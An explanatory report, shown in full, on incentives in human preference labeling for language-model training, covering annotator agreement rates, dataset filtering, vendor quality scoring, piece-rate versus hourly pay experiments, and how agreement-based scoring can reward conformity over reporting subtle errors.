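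Labelbox and HumanSignal describe scoring single-choice answers by plain match percentage, with no correction for chance. Under such a rule, an annotator's score depends partly on how lopsided the labels are in the batch they happen to get.

### How often annotators agree

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had graduate students relabel 720 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Two students judged each comparison and could choose either response or neither. They gave the same answer 59% of the time, for a kappa of 0.40. They chose opposite responses in 19% of comparisons, and in the other 22% one student had a preference and the other had none. The instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation, so a commercial project with detailed guidelines might get higher agreement.

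The same students also scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Dsouza and Kovatchev turned those scores into preferences, which matched the student's own direct comparisons only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students had agreed with each other. Most of the mismatches involved "neither", and students switched from one response to the other in 12% of cases.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a simpler test of self-agreement, in which the question stayed the same. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% where they had first called a response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the participants were judging how well an assistant had used their personal information, which is largely a matter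 of taste.

Even so, the 68% figure is useful for judging vendors' thresholds. By the same arithmetic as in the kappa example, someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time and the other one 20% will agree with themselves 68% of the time. Two such people with identical preferences would agree with each other at the same rate. A vendor that required 75% agreement between annotators would fail both of them for ordinary inconsistency.

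Some of this inconsistency may come from weak or absent preferences rather than carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that the task helps to shape, and some reflect no preference at all. High agreement doesn't show which kind a vendor has collected, since annotators with no real preference could still agree by responding to the same cue, such as tidy formatting.

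### Datasets that remove disagreement

Published agreement figures often describe data from which much of the disagreement has already been removed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement before and after this removal for an earlier NVIDIA dataset labeled by Scale AI's annotators. It measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement more the further apart the two labels are.

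The raw labels had a kappa of 0.489. NVIDIA kept the three closest labels for each comparison and dropped the comparison if those labels were more than two points apart. This removed 10% of the comparisons and raised kappa to 0.843. Of the 9,125 comparisons that remained, 22% had labels that averaged about zero. Dropping those as well left 7,118 pairs and a kappa of 0.878. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for NVIDIA's later, larger dataset, also after filtering. They credit strict recruitment and the removal of underperforming annotators as well as the filtering.

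Keeping only the three closest labels raises agreement even when the labels are worthless. Suppose five annotators each choose between "Response 1 is better" and "Response 2 is better" by tossing a coin. At least three of them must make the same choice, so the three closest labels always agree perfectly and kappa rises from 0 to 1. NVIDIA's annotators weren't choosing at random, since their raw figure of 0.489 is well above 0. But that figure is a much better guide to how consistent they were than 0.878.

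The number of annotators affects what happens when some of them dissent. On NVIDIA's scale, negative numbers favor Response 1 and positive numbers favor Response 2. If one of three annotators looks up the 2008 final, the labels might be −2, −1 and 2. The lowest and highest are four points apart, so NVIDIA drops the comparison and the mistake stays out of the training data. If two of five look it up, the labels might be −2, −1, −1, 2 and 2. NVIDIA then keeps the three negative labels, and the wrong preference goes into the training data as a confident label.

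Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried filtering out the comparisons with the widest disagreements, 13% of the total, which raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.64. They concluded that the remaining data was high quality. But removing disagreements should be expected to raise agreement, and they had no correct answers to test the labels against. When the students rated responses one at a time, they disagreed widely on mostly different items, with an overlap of only about 25%. A comparison that seems too subjective in one format may not seem so in another, so a developer that discards it may be losing a usable example.

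Developers can also account for annotators' consistency during training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that does this instead of treating every preference pair as equally valid. It improved results on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method works best when the data identifies who gave each label, which NVIDIA's earlier dataset doesn't. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the filter kept excluding the same few annotators, or whether those annotators were the most careless or the most careful.

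On subjective prompts, annotators may disagree without any of them being wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that when a request has several valid readings, the way a developer combines the labels determines which readings the reward model learns.

### What a score controls

A low score can cost an annotator far more than the pay for one task. If a reviewer rejects a $6 comparison on a project that pays only for accepted work, the annotator loses $6. If the vendor removes an annotator for a low score when they had 100 hours of work left at $30 an hour, the annotator loses $3,000, minus whatever they can earn elsewhere.

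These systems typically remove annotators who score poorly. Label Studio advises customers to mix gold questions into normal tasks and automatically pause anyone who drops below the threshold. A copy of Outlier's *Contributor Facing FAQs* warns that big drops in accuracy or many bad reviews can lead to permanent removal from a project, and that poor results on several projects may mean fewer offers of work. The copy is on a demonstration site, not Outlier's own, so it may be out of date or incomplete. It also states that people who fail an assessment can't retake it or find out which answers fell short, so an annotator who failed because the answer key was wrong would have no way of knowing.

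Scores can also affect pay more directly. Toloka encouraged customers to pay highly skilled workers more, and a worker's skill level could be based on agreement with the majority. According to Neevo's *What does work didn't meet quality standards mean*, the crowd-work platform still pays for the correct part of a job when another part fails, which is milder than outright rejection. It may also steer people who fail often toward other types of job.

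Good scores can bring privileges. In Scale AI's older Studio software, a customer could promote an annotator to reviewer, or mark someone as a "trusted annotator" who no longer had to take test tasks. If a customer promotes the annotators who agree most with existing reviewers, the new reviewers will probably share their habits, good and bad, and judge other annotators by them. On Alignerr, promotion would also move a pieceworker to an hourly wage.

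### Scale AI's checks in 2026

Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (June 29, 2026) is the most detailed recent account from a large vendor. It describes checks on individual tasks, whole datasets and workers.

Scale AI now uses AI agents for much of its task checking, in a system it calls Archie. The agents compare each annotation with the project's quality rules, and human experts review edge cases. Some agents check truthfulness, and some can search the web or debate one another before deciding. Scale AI tunes their prompts on a set of ideal examples and requires the system to perform as well as expert human reviewers before using it on a project.

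This could considerably change the argument about agreement scores. An agent that looks up the 2008 final will catch the mistake in the table even if all five annotators skimmed, and it can side with a lone dissenter against the majority. Scale AI doesn't state how often its agents search for facts in preference comparisons, or how many subtle errors they find. Matching expert reviewers is also a limited standard if the experts don't look things up either. Some independent evidence suggests that AI checkers can apply human standards well. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models working with human guidance and similar past examples reproduced a set of human-verified labels better than people working alone did. That test measured agreement with earlier labels, so it can't show whether the models would catch a mistake that the original annotators missed.

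Scale AI scores whole datasets on factors such as the variety and difficulty of the tasks, and the score is meant to predict how much the data will improve a customer's model. The company reports that AI labs accept 97% of its data on the first pass. This rate measures customer satisfaction more than accuracy, because a lab will accept a label preferring the tidy table if it finds nothing wrong with it.

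Scale AI checks annotators for text that a language model probably wrote, gibberish, and behavior patterns that suggest little effort. It uses another model to predict how well each person will do on a given project, based on their background and past work on Outlier, and decides which projects to offer them based on that prediction. Scale AI doesn't explain how much past reviews count in the prediction, so annotators can't know how much future work they would risk by disagreeing with a reviewer.

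## Whether pay per task makes annotators less careful

A piece rate doesn't pay for time spent checking, so a pieceworker's only financial reason to check is to avoid rejection. How careful pieceworkers are should therefore depend on how often reviewers reject careless work and what happens after a rejection.

### When checking pays

Suppose an annotator needs 6 minutes to read two answers and choose between them, and 12 minutes to check the facts as well. Checking then doubles the time per comparison, so it raises hourly earnings only if it more than doubles the share of work that reviewers accept. In general, checking pays if

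(share accepted with checking) / (share accepted without) > (time with checking) / (time without)

Now suppose that one comparison in ten contains a subtle error that changes the right choice, and that the reviewer looks facts up in one comparison out of four. An annotator who never checks will lose 2.5% of their work to rejection (0.1 × 0.25). Even if an annotator who always checks loses none, they will have only about 2.6% more work accepted for the same number of comparisons (1 / 0.975 ≈ 1.026). Checking therefore raises hourly earnings only if it adds less than 2.6% to the time, which is about nine seconds on a six-minute comparison.

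The developer would want much more checking than that. A wrong label that the reviewer misses has no consequences for the annotator, but it still goes into the reward model's training data.

The threat of removal from a project can cancel the financial gain from skipping checks. At $6 a comparison, an annotator who skips the checks finishes two in 12 minutes and earns $11.70 on average, while one who checks earns $6. If removal would cost the annotator $3,000 in future work, as in the earlier example, a 4% chance that any one rejection leads to removal is enough to offset the difference. Pieceworkers with a lot of work to lose may therefore check carefully even if reviewers rarely catch anything. Annotators seldom know the real odds, so their beliefs about them probably matter more.

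### The multitask model

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a general model of this problem in 1991. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) sets out a simple version, in which a worker divides effort between quantity, which the employer can count and reward, and quality, which it can't. Even without a reward for output, the worker puts some effort into both, perhaps out of concern for the employer or to avoid boredom. Extra effort on either one makes effort on the other harder.

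Let *x* be the worker's effort on quantity, and *y* the effort on quality, each measured from its unrewarded level. One formula with the right properties is

cost = ½(*x*² + *y*² + *xy*)

If the employer pays α for each unit of effort on quantity, *x*, the worker chooses *x* and effort on quality, *y*, to maximize α*x* minus the cost. This requires *x* + *y*/2 = α and *y* + *x*/2 = 0, so *x* = 4α/3 and *y* = −2α/3. A piece rate of 3 therefore raises effort on quantity by 4 and lowers effort on quality by 2.

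The fall in quality comes entirely from the *xy* term. Without it, *y* would stay at zero and the piece rate would raise output without lowering quality. In preference labeling this term should be large, because an annotator can't spend the same minute checking one comparison and starting the next.

Holmström and Milgrom's model helps explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could easily count output. By the same reasoning, preference labeling is a poor candidate for piece rates, since comparisons are easy to count and subtle errors are hard to see. But the model assumes that the employer can't reward or punish quality at all, and vendors can do so to some extent. Experiments on piece rates have had mixed results, which seem to depend largely on whether workers expected anyone to notice bad work.

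### Experiments where quality fell

Hong and colleagues tested the model in five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian, where 126 workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of it and didn't record who had made the items they inspected. In one round, usually a day, each worker earned a bonus for every item above an hourly target. In another, they received only a letter of encouragement. The bonus came to about 40% of base pay. Inspectors working for the researchers secretly checked every item.

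Compared with the letter, the bonus raised output by 16% and the defect rate by 72%. The effect was concentrated among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29% and defect rate by 97%. Among workers already on a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7% and the increase in defects was not statistically significant. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), reports the same pattern.

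The result for the pieceworkers doesn't show that piece rates are harmless. People who already prioritize speed have less room to speed up, so the model predicts a smaller change for them. The researchers would have had to move them to an hourly wage to find out how the piece rate had already affected their work.

Unlike these factories, labeling vendors know who produced each label, so an annotator has more reason than a clock packer to avoid mistakes that a reviewer might catch. But knowing who produced the label makes no difference if the reviewer also misses a subtle error.

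A second experiment is closer to preference labeling because it asked people to find things that are easy to miss. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) had 356 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, look for signs of planets in graphs of stars' brightness. A planet passing in front of its star causes a brief dip, which can be hard to tell from noise. The researchers used graphs with artificial dips, so they knew what people should find. They randomly assigned each person to one of three pay rules, none of which tied pay to accuracy, and set the rates to give roughly similar hourly earnings.

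| Pay rule | Seconds per graph | Share of dips found | Share of marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per graph | 21 | 45.4% | 66.0% |
| Per minute | 35 | 49.7% | 71.3% |
| Per dip marked | 28 | 48.5% | 63.5% |

People paid per graph worked fastest and found the fewest dips, and they did especially badly on the hardest graphs. People paid for each dip they marked were more likely to mark dips that weren't there. Both results fit the multitask model, but the differences are modest. Workers paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph, though they were idle for some of the extra time, and found only about four more dips in every hundred.

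A buyer might reasonably decide that the extra accuracy wasn't worth the money. At 8 cents a minute, each graph cost about 4.6 cents, compared with 3.3 cents under the piece rate. The price of 100 graphs at the minute rate would have bought 140 judgments at the piece rate, so the buyer could have shown some of the graphs to more people. That would help if different people missed different dips, but much less with faults that nearly everyone misses.

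The pieceworkers did surprisingly well given that they could have clicked through each graph after the minimum five seconds. When asked why they had stopped, many participants said they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Some wanted to do the job properly, and others feared that a rejection would damage their record on the site.

### Experiments where quality held up

The best-known study of piece rates looked at windshield installers at the Safelite Glass Corporation, which in 1994 and 1995 moved them from an hourly wage to about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of around $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) reports that output per worker rose by 44%. The working-paper version (Lazear, 1996) puts the rise at 36% and estimates that the same installer fitted 20% more windows after the switch. The rest of the increase came largely from piece rates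 helping Safelite keep and attract faster installers.

Later economists cite Safelite as a case where a piece rate didn't harm quality. Most bad installations soon led to a broken windshield, and the company could easily identify the installer, who had to buy the replacement glass and fit it unpaid. Safelite sometimes gave the unpaid repair to a random colleague at the same shop, who then had a reason to complain to the original installer.

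The equivalent in preference labeling would be to make annotators redo faulty comparisons without pay. Vendors already do something like this when a reviewer sends work back. But a label preferring the wrong table looks the same as a good one, so reviewers would never send back most of the faults that matter here.

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found that a piece rate could even improve quality. They hired temporary workers for two days to pack letters for a charity appeal. The workers had to match each letter to its address label, add the right enclosures, and look up the household in a long list. One group of 35 earned $9 an hour, and another of 31 earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. Both groups packed 13 or 14 envelopes an hour. The pieceworkers made 0.20 mistakes per envelope in the address records, compared with 0.49 for the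 hourly group, even though the records were the slow part of the job and nobody collected them until the end of the day. The pieceworkers also made fewer serious mistakes, such as sending a letter to the wrong household, but the statistical evidence for that was weaker.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues think the workers took the piece rate as a sign of close supervision, because an employer who counts every envelope might well be checking what is inside. To test this, they had students play managers and workers in a laboratory. Some managers could detect poor quality, and those managers could also offer a piece rate at no extra cost. Quality could be 1 (low) or 2 (high) in each round. When a computer chose the pay rule at random, so that workers could learn nothing about the manager from it, average quality was 1.2 under the piece rate and 1.4 under flat pay. When the managers chose, it was 1.8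 under the piece rate and 1.3 under flat pay.

The researchers also tested whether the pieceworkers had simply been grateful for earning more. They paid another group of envelope packers $18 an hour, twice the going rate, and the number of mistakes hardly changed.

This is good evidence that piece rates don't always make people careless, but there are two reasons to doubt that it applies to annotators. First, the envelope packers earned about $10.60 an hour, of which only $2.60 depended on how many envelopes they packed. On Mindrift, all of a trainer's pay depends on the number of approved tasks. Second, the packers were new to the job and had only two days to find out how closely anyone was checking their work. An annotator who has worked on a project for months has seen which mistakes reviewers catch, and will probably notice if reviewers never look up facts.

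### What people do when they fear rejection

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, measured how the fear of rejection affects workers' care. They paid 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. On that site, workers whose work is rejected lose the payment and some of their reputation. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one mistake, people found 1.5 fewer on average, so the vague possibility of rejection had been making them more careful.

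An accuracy bonus also helped. People who could earn an extra $1 for finding 75% of the mistakes that others had found caught 1.3 more mistakes than people offered only the basic 50 cents. In another experiment, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect.

More surprisingly, an unconditional extra $1 worked about as well as the bonus. Ho and colleagues suggest that people with more money at stake tried harder to avoid rejection. But a 2009 study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, also on Mechanical Turk, found that higher piece rates led people to do more tasks but not better ones. Ho and colleagues think the participants in that study had a clearer idea of what was expected, and so had less reason to do extra work to avoid rejection. If they are right, a vendor that raises its piece rate from $6 to $8 per comparison will get more careful work only from annotators who are unsure what work will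 be accepted.

Mason and Watts also found that people put in more effort when they were paid only after finishing a bundle of tasks than when they were paid for each one. Their study is evidence against the simplest kind of piece rate, but it didn't compare piece rates with an hourly wage.

Uncertainty about the standard seems to have helped in another of Ho and colleagues' experiments. They offered some people a bonus for finding five mistakes and others a bonus for finding 25% of the mistakes other workers had found. Each article had 20 mistakes, so the two targets were about the same, but people given the vaguer one found 1.9 more mistakes. Vendors often leave their standards unclear too. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 14% of data workers said their employer had made the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. The uncertainty may make some of them more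 careful, but it also makes it hard to know where care is needed. One worker told the researchers that people can't improve if they don't know why their work was rejected.

### Where extra time improves the work

Piece rates can make work less accurate only if spending more time would have made it more accurate. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks. In proofreading, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, and people who spent longer looking for differences between pairs of images also did better. Spending longer made no clear difference in transcribing handwriting or short clips of accented speech, and bonuses made little difference either. Most people could already read the handwriting, and those who couldn't understand an accent didn't seem to understand it any better by trying harder.

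As with the accented speech, extra time may help little with some preference comparisons, such as choosing between two poems about a goldfish after reading both. Comparisons with a checkable fact are more like proofreading, because an annotator who keeps looking is more likely to find the error. Piece rates should therefore do the most harm on factual comparisons, which are also where subtle errors occur.

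The most recent evidence for short task times comes from image classification. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, limited how long people could view each image, to even out hourly earnings under a fixed price per image. Accuracy fell only slightly as the viewing time got shorter, and participants tended to prefer the shorter limits.

This probably doesn't carry over to long written answers. People can often classify a picture at a glance, and everything they need is on the screen. To find the mistake about the 2008 final, an annotator has to read both answers and then consult another source. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 3 minutes and 20 seconds to read two 400-word answers once, so a 4-minute limit leaves 40 seconds for checking. Cutting the limit by one-eighth, to 3 minutes and 30 seconds, reduces the time for checking by three-quarters,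 to 10 seconds.

Lim and colleagues also found that combining several people's answers still identified the difficult images when viewing times were short. But when a response contains a subtle error, annotators who run out of time may all choose the same wrong answer, and the comparison will look easy because they agree.

### What the vendors recommend

Vendors disagree about which pay rule produces better data. In its advice to AI developers, Mercor generally recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. It warns that annotators on a piece rate take shortcuts, speed through the instructions and do just enough to avoid disciplinary action. It also expects them to pick easier, shorter tasks, which would leave the developer with too few difficult examples. Paying more for difficult tasks could help, but someone would have to keep judging each task's difficulty. Mercor adds that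 instructions tend to change within a month, and the vendor then has to set a new price per task.

The labeling company Pareto takes the opposite view in *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?*. It surveyed what it calls expert workers, including PhD holders and language specialists, and reports that they strongly preferred pay per task. They felt that an hourly wage undervalued people who could work quickly without making more mistakes. Pareto also argues that hourly workers may slow down to earn more, and that clients like knowing in advance what each task will cost.

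Neither company publishes error rates to support its position, and both have a commercial interest in the question. Mercor takes a fixed percentage of what annotators earn, so it earns more when they work more hours. It admits that this kind of arrangement can tempt vendors to recommend overqualified people. Pareto sells labeled data and wants to recruit the fast workers who would earn most from a piece rate. It doesn't state how many people answered its survey, and it acknowledges that published research has found labelers in general prefer hourly pay.

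Pareto's argument still deserves some weight, because Lazear found that part of Safelite's gain came from attracting and keeping better installers. A vendor that pays by the task might also attract better annotators. But Safelite could see which installers were good at the job. If a vendor mainly sees how fast annotators work, a piece rate may attract people who are fast because they don't check.

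Pareto and Mercor disagree less about difficult work than they first appear to. Pareto accepts that hourly pay is more practical when tasks are complex, unpredictable or constantly changing, or when annotators are still learning. Comparing two long factual answers often meets all of these conditions. Mercor suggests limiting the paid time per task to stop hourly workers from taking too long, but warns that this discourages people from taking on complex tasks.

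### Time pressure on hourly workers

Hourly workers have to hurry too, which is an objection to blaming piece rates for carelessness. One example is GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff help Google's engineers with projects such as the Gemini assistant, according to The Nation (2025). One worker on its Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task and close monitoring of her times. Another said that the man in charge of the Google rating work warned in a meeting that people who didn't get their times down would lose their jobs.

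Similar complaints go back to Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a Bloomberg report on contractors at Appen and Accenture who reviewed Bard's answers very quickly for as little as $14 an hour.

Mercor blames piece rates for workers avoiding difficult tasks, but time targets seem to encourage this too. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than 60% of workers said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so every week. Skipping a task is better than guessing if someone with more time picks it up. But according to the survey's report, Google began encouraging raters in late 2024 to judge the parts of specialized answers they understood, after previously telling them to pass on work outside their expertise. A rater who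 follows that advice could miss a technical error regardless of how they are paid.

The researchers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented. Even so, the accounts show that an hourly wage doesn't guarantee time to check. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, people paid by the minute could spend as long as they liked on each graph within a one-hour session, provided they didn't sit idle. The difference between a pieceworker and an hourly worker with a strict five-minute target is probably smaller than the difference Mao and colleagues measured.

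Although the objection doesn't justify piece rates, it suggests that a developer worried about subtle errors should ask the vendor how much time annotators get for a difficult comparison and who pays for any extra time they need.

### Chatbots and rented accounts

An annotator could avoid judging the answers at all by pasting both into a chatbot and submitting its choice and reason as their own. NVIDIA's ban on language models and Scale AI's screening for machine-written text suggest that the industry sees this as a real risk, though they don't show how common it is. A chatbot that searches the web might find the mistake about Italy when a hurried person wouldn't. But the developer, who is paying for human preferences, would get the model's instead, including any bias it has toward tidy tables.

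Other people rent or buy access to someone else's account. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as buyers and sellers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that offered accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. The person named on the account lives in a richer country with higher pay rates, while someone elsewhere does the tasks for a share of the earnings. Six people in Kenya responded when the reporters offered 40% of an account's earnings. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%.

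A smaller share doesn't in itself make rushing more attractive, because someone who keeps 40% of every payment earns 40% as much at any speed. The larger problem is that suspension matters less to someone who can switch to another account. One man told the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he had a team ready to work on others. But replacing an account isn't always easy. One seller took $100 from the reporters, then demanded another $50 without handing anything over. Another of the Kenyan workers said that many accounts were suspended for poor work, so he at least had a reason to be careful. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates suspicious accounts where necessary, but it didn't directly answer whether it could be certain who was doing the work.

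## Whether agreement scores reward saying what others will say

An annotator who spots an error still has to decide whether to report it. If the vendor scores annotators by agreement, that decision depends partly on what the annotator expects others to do. The simplest case is output agreement, which pays an annotator only for giving the same answer as another annotator. None of the vendors described above pays exactly this way, but many consider agreement when deciding who stays on a project and who gets the next one.

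### When reporting an error pays

Suppose an annotator has looked up the 2008 final and knows that Response 1, the table, is wrong. Under output agreement, the annotator earns $1 if their choice matches a second annotator's choice, which they can't see. Let *q* be the probability that the second annotator chooses Response 2.

expected pay for choosing Response 2 = *q* × $1

expected pay for choosing Response 1 = (1 − *q*) × $1

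Choosing Response 2 pays more only if *q* is above one half. The match record affects the annotator's pay only through what it suggests about the other person. A subtle error is by definition one most annotators don't report, so an annotator who realizes an error is subtle should expect to earn more by ignoring it. If *q* is 0.3, the annotator earns an average of 30 cents by reporting the error and 70 cents by ignoring it.

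People who miss the error may still choose the right answer for other reasons. If the second annotator checks and reports the error with probability *d*, and otherwise chooses Response 2 with probability *s*, then

*q* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*s*

When the two answers look equally good, *s* is 0.5, and even a small chance that the other person has checked raises *q* above one half. If nine in ten skimmers prefer the table, *s* is 0.1, and reporting the error is more likely to produce agreement only if *d* is above 44%. Output agreement therefore discourages reporting errors mainly when the faulty answer looks better.

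Scoring against a majority doesn't change the threshold. With five annotators, a label matches the majority if at least two of the other four annotators chose the same response. If each of those four has a 40% chance of choosing Response 2, an annotator who chooses Response 2 matches the majority 52% of the time, and one who chooses Response 1 matches it 82% of the time.

A cutoff puts less pressure on annotators to match others than pay per match does. Suppose a vendor removes annotators who score below 65%, and one comparison in ten contains a subtle error. An annotator with a score of 85% who starts reporting every one of these errors, and loses the match each time, falls to 75% and keeps the job. An annotator at 68% would fall to 58% and be removed. A newcomer whose score rests on three answers is also at risk, because each mismatch changes the score a lot. The fourth premise of the argument,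 that agreement scoring discourages lone dissent, therefore probably applies most to annotators who are new or already near the cutoff.

### Honest and uninformative equilibria

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Output agreement usually has several equilibria.

Assume again that one comparison in ten contains an error, and that skimmers are always misled by it. If everyone else checks and reports errors, an annotator who does the same matches every time, while one who skims matches 90% of the time. If everyone else skims, these rates are reversed, so honest checking lowers an annotator's score. Leaving aside the time and effort that checking takes, both patterns are equilibria, because no annotator gains by switching alone, even if everyone would prefer the other pattern.

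The honest equilibrium is fragile because checking takes time. If checking takes six extra minutes and a match pays $1, an annotator whose peers all check honestly gains 10 cents by checking too, which is $1 an hour. To pay $30 an hour for those six minutes, the vendor would have to offer $30 per match. Skimming remains an equilibrium however large the bonus is.

An equilibrium is uninformative if people's reports don't depend on anything they learned about the task. If all annotators choose Response 1 every time, they match every time, and the labels are worthless. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014), Waggoner and Chen proved that this problem is virtually unavoidable when the buyer cannot verify the answers.

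### Common knowledge and private knowledge

Waggoner and Chen also worked out what output agreement can elicit at best. They started from the ESP Game, an online game in which two players see the same picture and score when they both type the same word. A player who recognizes a woodcock may type "bird" because the other player might not know what a woodcock is.

Waggoner and Chen showed that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which people report the right answer according to their common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If people are labeling a picture of a woodcock, it is common knowledge that the animal is a bird, but it may not be common knowledge that it is a woodcock. They also proved that no other rule can guarantee a more specific answer unless its designer assumes something about what the participants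 know.

In the football example, most annotators would expect others to notice the error in an answer that names Brazil as European champion. But only those who looked up the 2008 opponent would know who it was.

Two people may even suppress an error that both have noticed. One of Waggoner and Chen's examples shows how, with its numbers applied here to two hypothetical annotators, Maya and Leo. Maya checks everything, while Leo notices only glaring errors. The table is right in 40% of comparisons, contains an error that only Maya will notice in 35%, and contains one that both will notice in 25%. They know these percentages and each other's habits, but Maya can't tell which errors Leo will notice.

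1. Leo starts out honest. When he sees no error, the table is right 53% of the time (40 out of 75), so he chooses it. He chooses Response 2 only when he sees an error.
2. Maya sees an error in 60% of comparisons, and Leo will have noticed it in only 25 of those 60. She therefore matches him more often by choosing the table whether or not it contains an error.
3. Leo works out that Maya always chooses the table, so he always chooses it too.

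They now pick the table every time, although it is wrong in 60% of comparisons and both know it is wrong in 25%. Neither can earn more by changing alone. Always choosing Response 2 would also be an equilibrium, and a better one for the developer, but this reasoning doesn't lead to it.

Few annotators will reason this way on purpose, but they could learn by trial and error to choose the labels others choose if their own judgments keep failing to match.

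### Why cleverer rules don't solve the problem

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to reward honesty without anyone knowing the truth, by comparing annotators' reports in more elaborate ways than agreement scores do. Some of these rules subtract the agreement expected by chance, so people who always choose Response 1 earn nothing. For a while, such corrections seemed able to make honest work the best-paid equilibrium.

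In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved that no general rule for scoring agreement can guarantee that careful, truthful reports score highest. Earlier work had assumed that each person had only one piece of information to report. Their example was students grading one another's essays, who can either read an essay closely or glance at its length, formatting and grammar. The argument also applies to annotators.

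1. Each annotator can obtain two signals about a comparison. One takes effort, such as a judgment based on checking the facts. The other is free and visible to everyone, such as which answer is longer.
2. The vendor sees only the reports and doesn't know in advance what pattern careful reports would form. It therefore can't tell which signal people are reporting.
3. The free signal may happen to produce a pattern of reports that pays at least as well as the careful one. At least one such case must exist, because the two patterns could be identical.
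4. In that case, annotators who all report the free signal earn at least as much as careful ones and save the effort. Every one of them is better off than if they had all been careful.

Choosing the longer answer may well pay more than judging carefully, since everyone sees the same lengths while careful people sometimes disagree. Suppose one answer in each comparison is clearly longer, and the longer answer is Response 1 half the time. Suppose also that careful annotators agree with each other 80% of the time and choose Response 1 half the time. The table shows average pay per comparison at $1 a match, with and without a correction for chance agreement of the kind Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown discuss.

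| What everyone does | Matches | Simple output agreement | Chance agreement subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses Response 1 | 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Checks both answers | 80% | $0.80 | $0.30 |
| Chooses the longer answer | 100% | $1.00 | $0.50 |

The correction removes the reward for blindly choosing Response 1, but choosing the longer answer still pays better than checking, even before counting the time checking takes. A labeler who checks while everyone else picks the longer answer does even worse. If the longer answer is better half the time, that labeler matches the others 50% of the time and earns nothing after the correction.

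The proof covers rules that use only the participants' own reports, work for any group of three or more, and need no advance knowledge of how the signals behave. It shows that every such rule fails in some setting, but a rule could still work well in others. It compares payments across equilibria and doesn't predict which equilibrium people will settle on.

These conditions fit majority scoring fairly well, but not gold questions or reviewers who look facts up, because those bring in outside information. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose having a trusted evaluator check some of the work. A vendor can also test whether an annotator's choices follow answer length too closely, but annotators could still coordinate on headings, a confident tone or anything else the vendor hasn't thought to test.

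### Experiments where paying for agreement helped

The problem is possible in theory, but experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether it occurs in practice. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested a range of social and financial incentives on people doing content analysis in an online labor market. Participants were more accurate when they were both asked to think about how their peers would respond and given a financial incentive. Most other incentives had weak effects.

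Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, describe that task as classifying the content of a website. They also describe an experiment in which Huang and Fu (2013) asked people to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching one randomly chosen person improved the accuracy of the counts more than a bonus for matching a known correct answer.

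In the earlier tasks, no answer was much more likely than the others, so people had no obvious wrong answer to converge on. Faltings and colleagues saw this as a gap in the evidence and set out to give people such an answer.

They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. The right answer was 34. Some workers read beforehand that earlier images had contained 60 devices on average, others read that the average was 34, and the rest got no hint. The researchers ran each version in two batches of 50 tasks and compared several pay rules, including these four:

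- **Flat pay:** 5 cents.
- **Vague bonus:** 1 cent, plus 4 cents for a "reasonable count".
- **Matching bonus:** 1 cent, plus 4 cents for coming within one of another worker's count.
- **Peer Truth Serum:** 1 cent, plus a bonus for matching another worker's count that depends on the answer. A match near the hinted number earned 1 cent, and a match anywhere else earned 6.

The table gives the gap between the workers' average count and 34.

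| Pay rule | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Vague bonus | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Matching bonus | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer Truth Serum | – | 0.80 | 2.17 |

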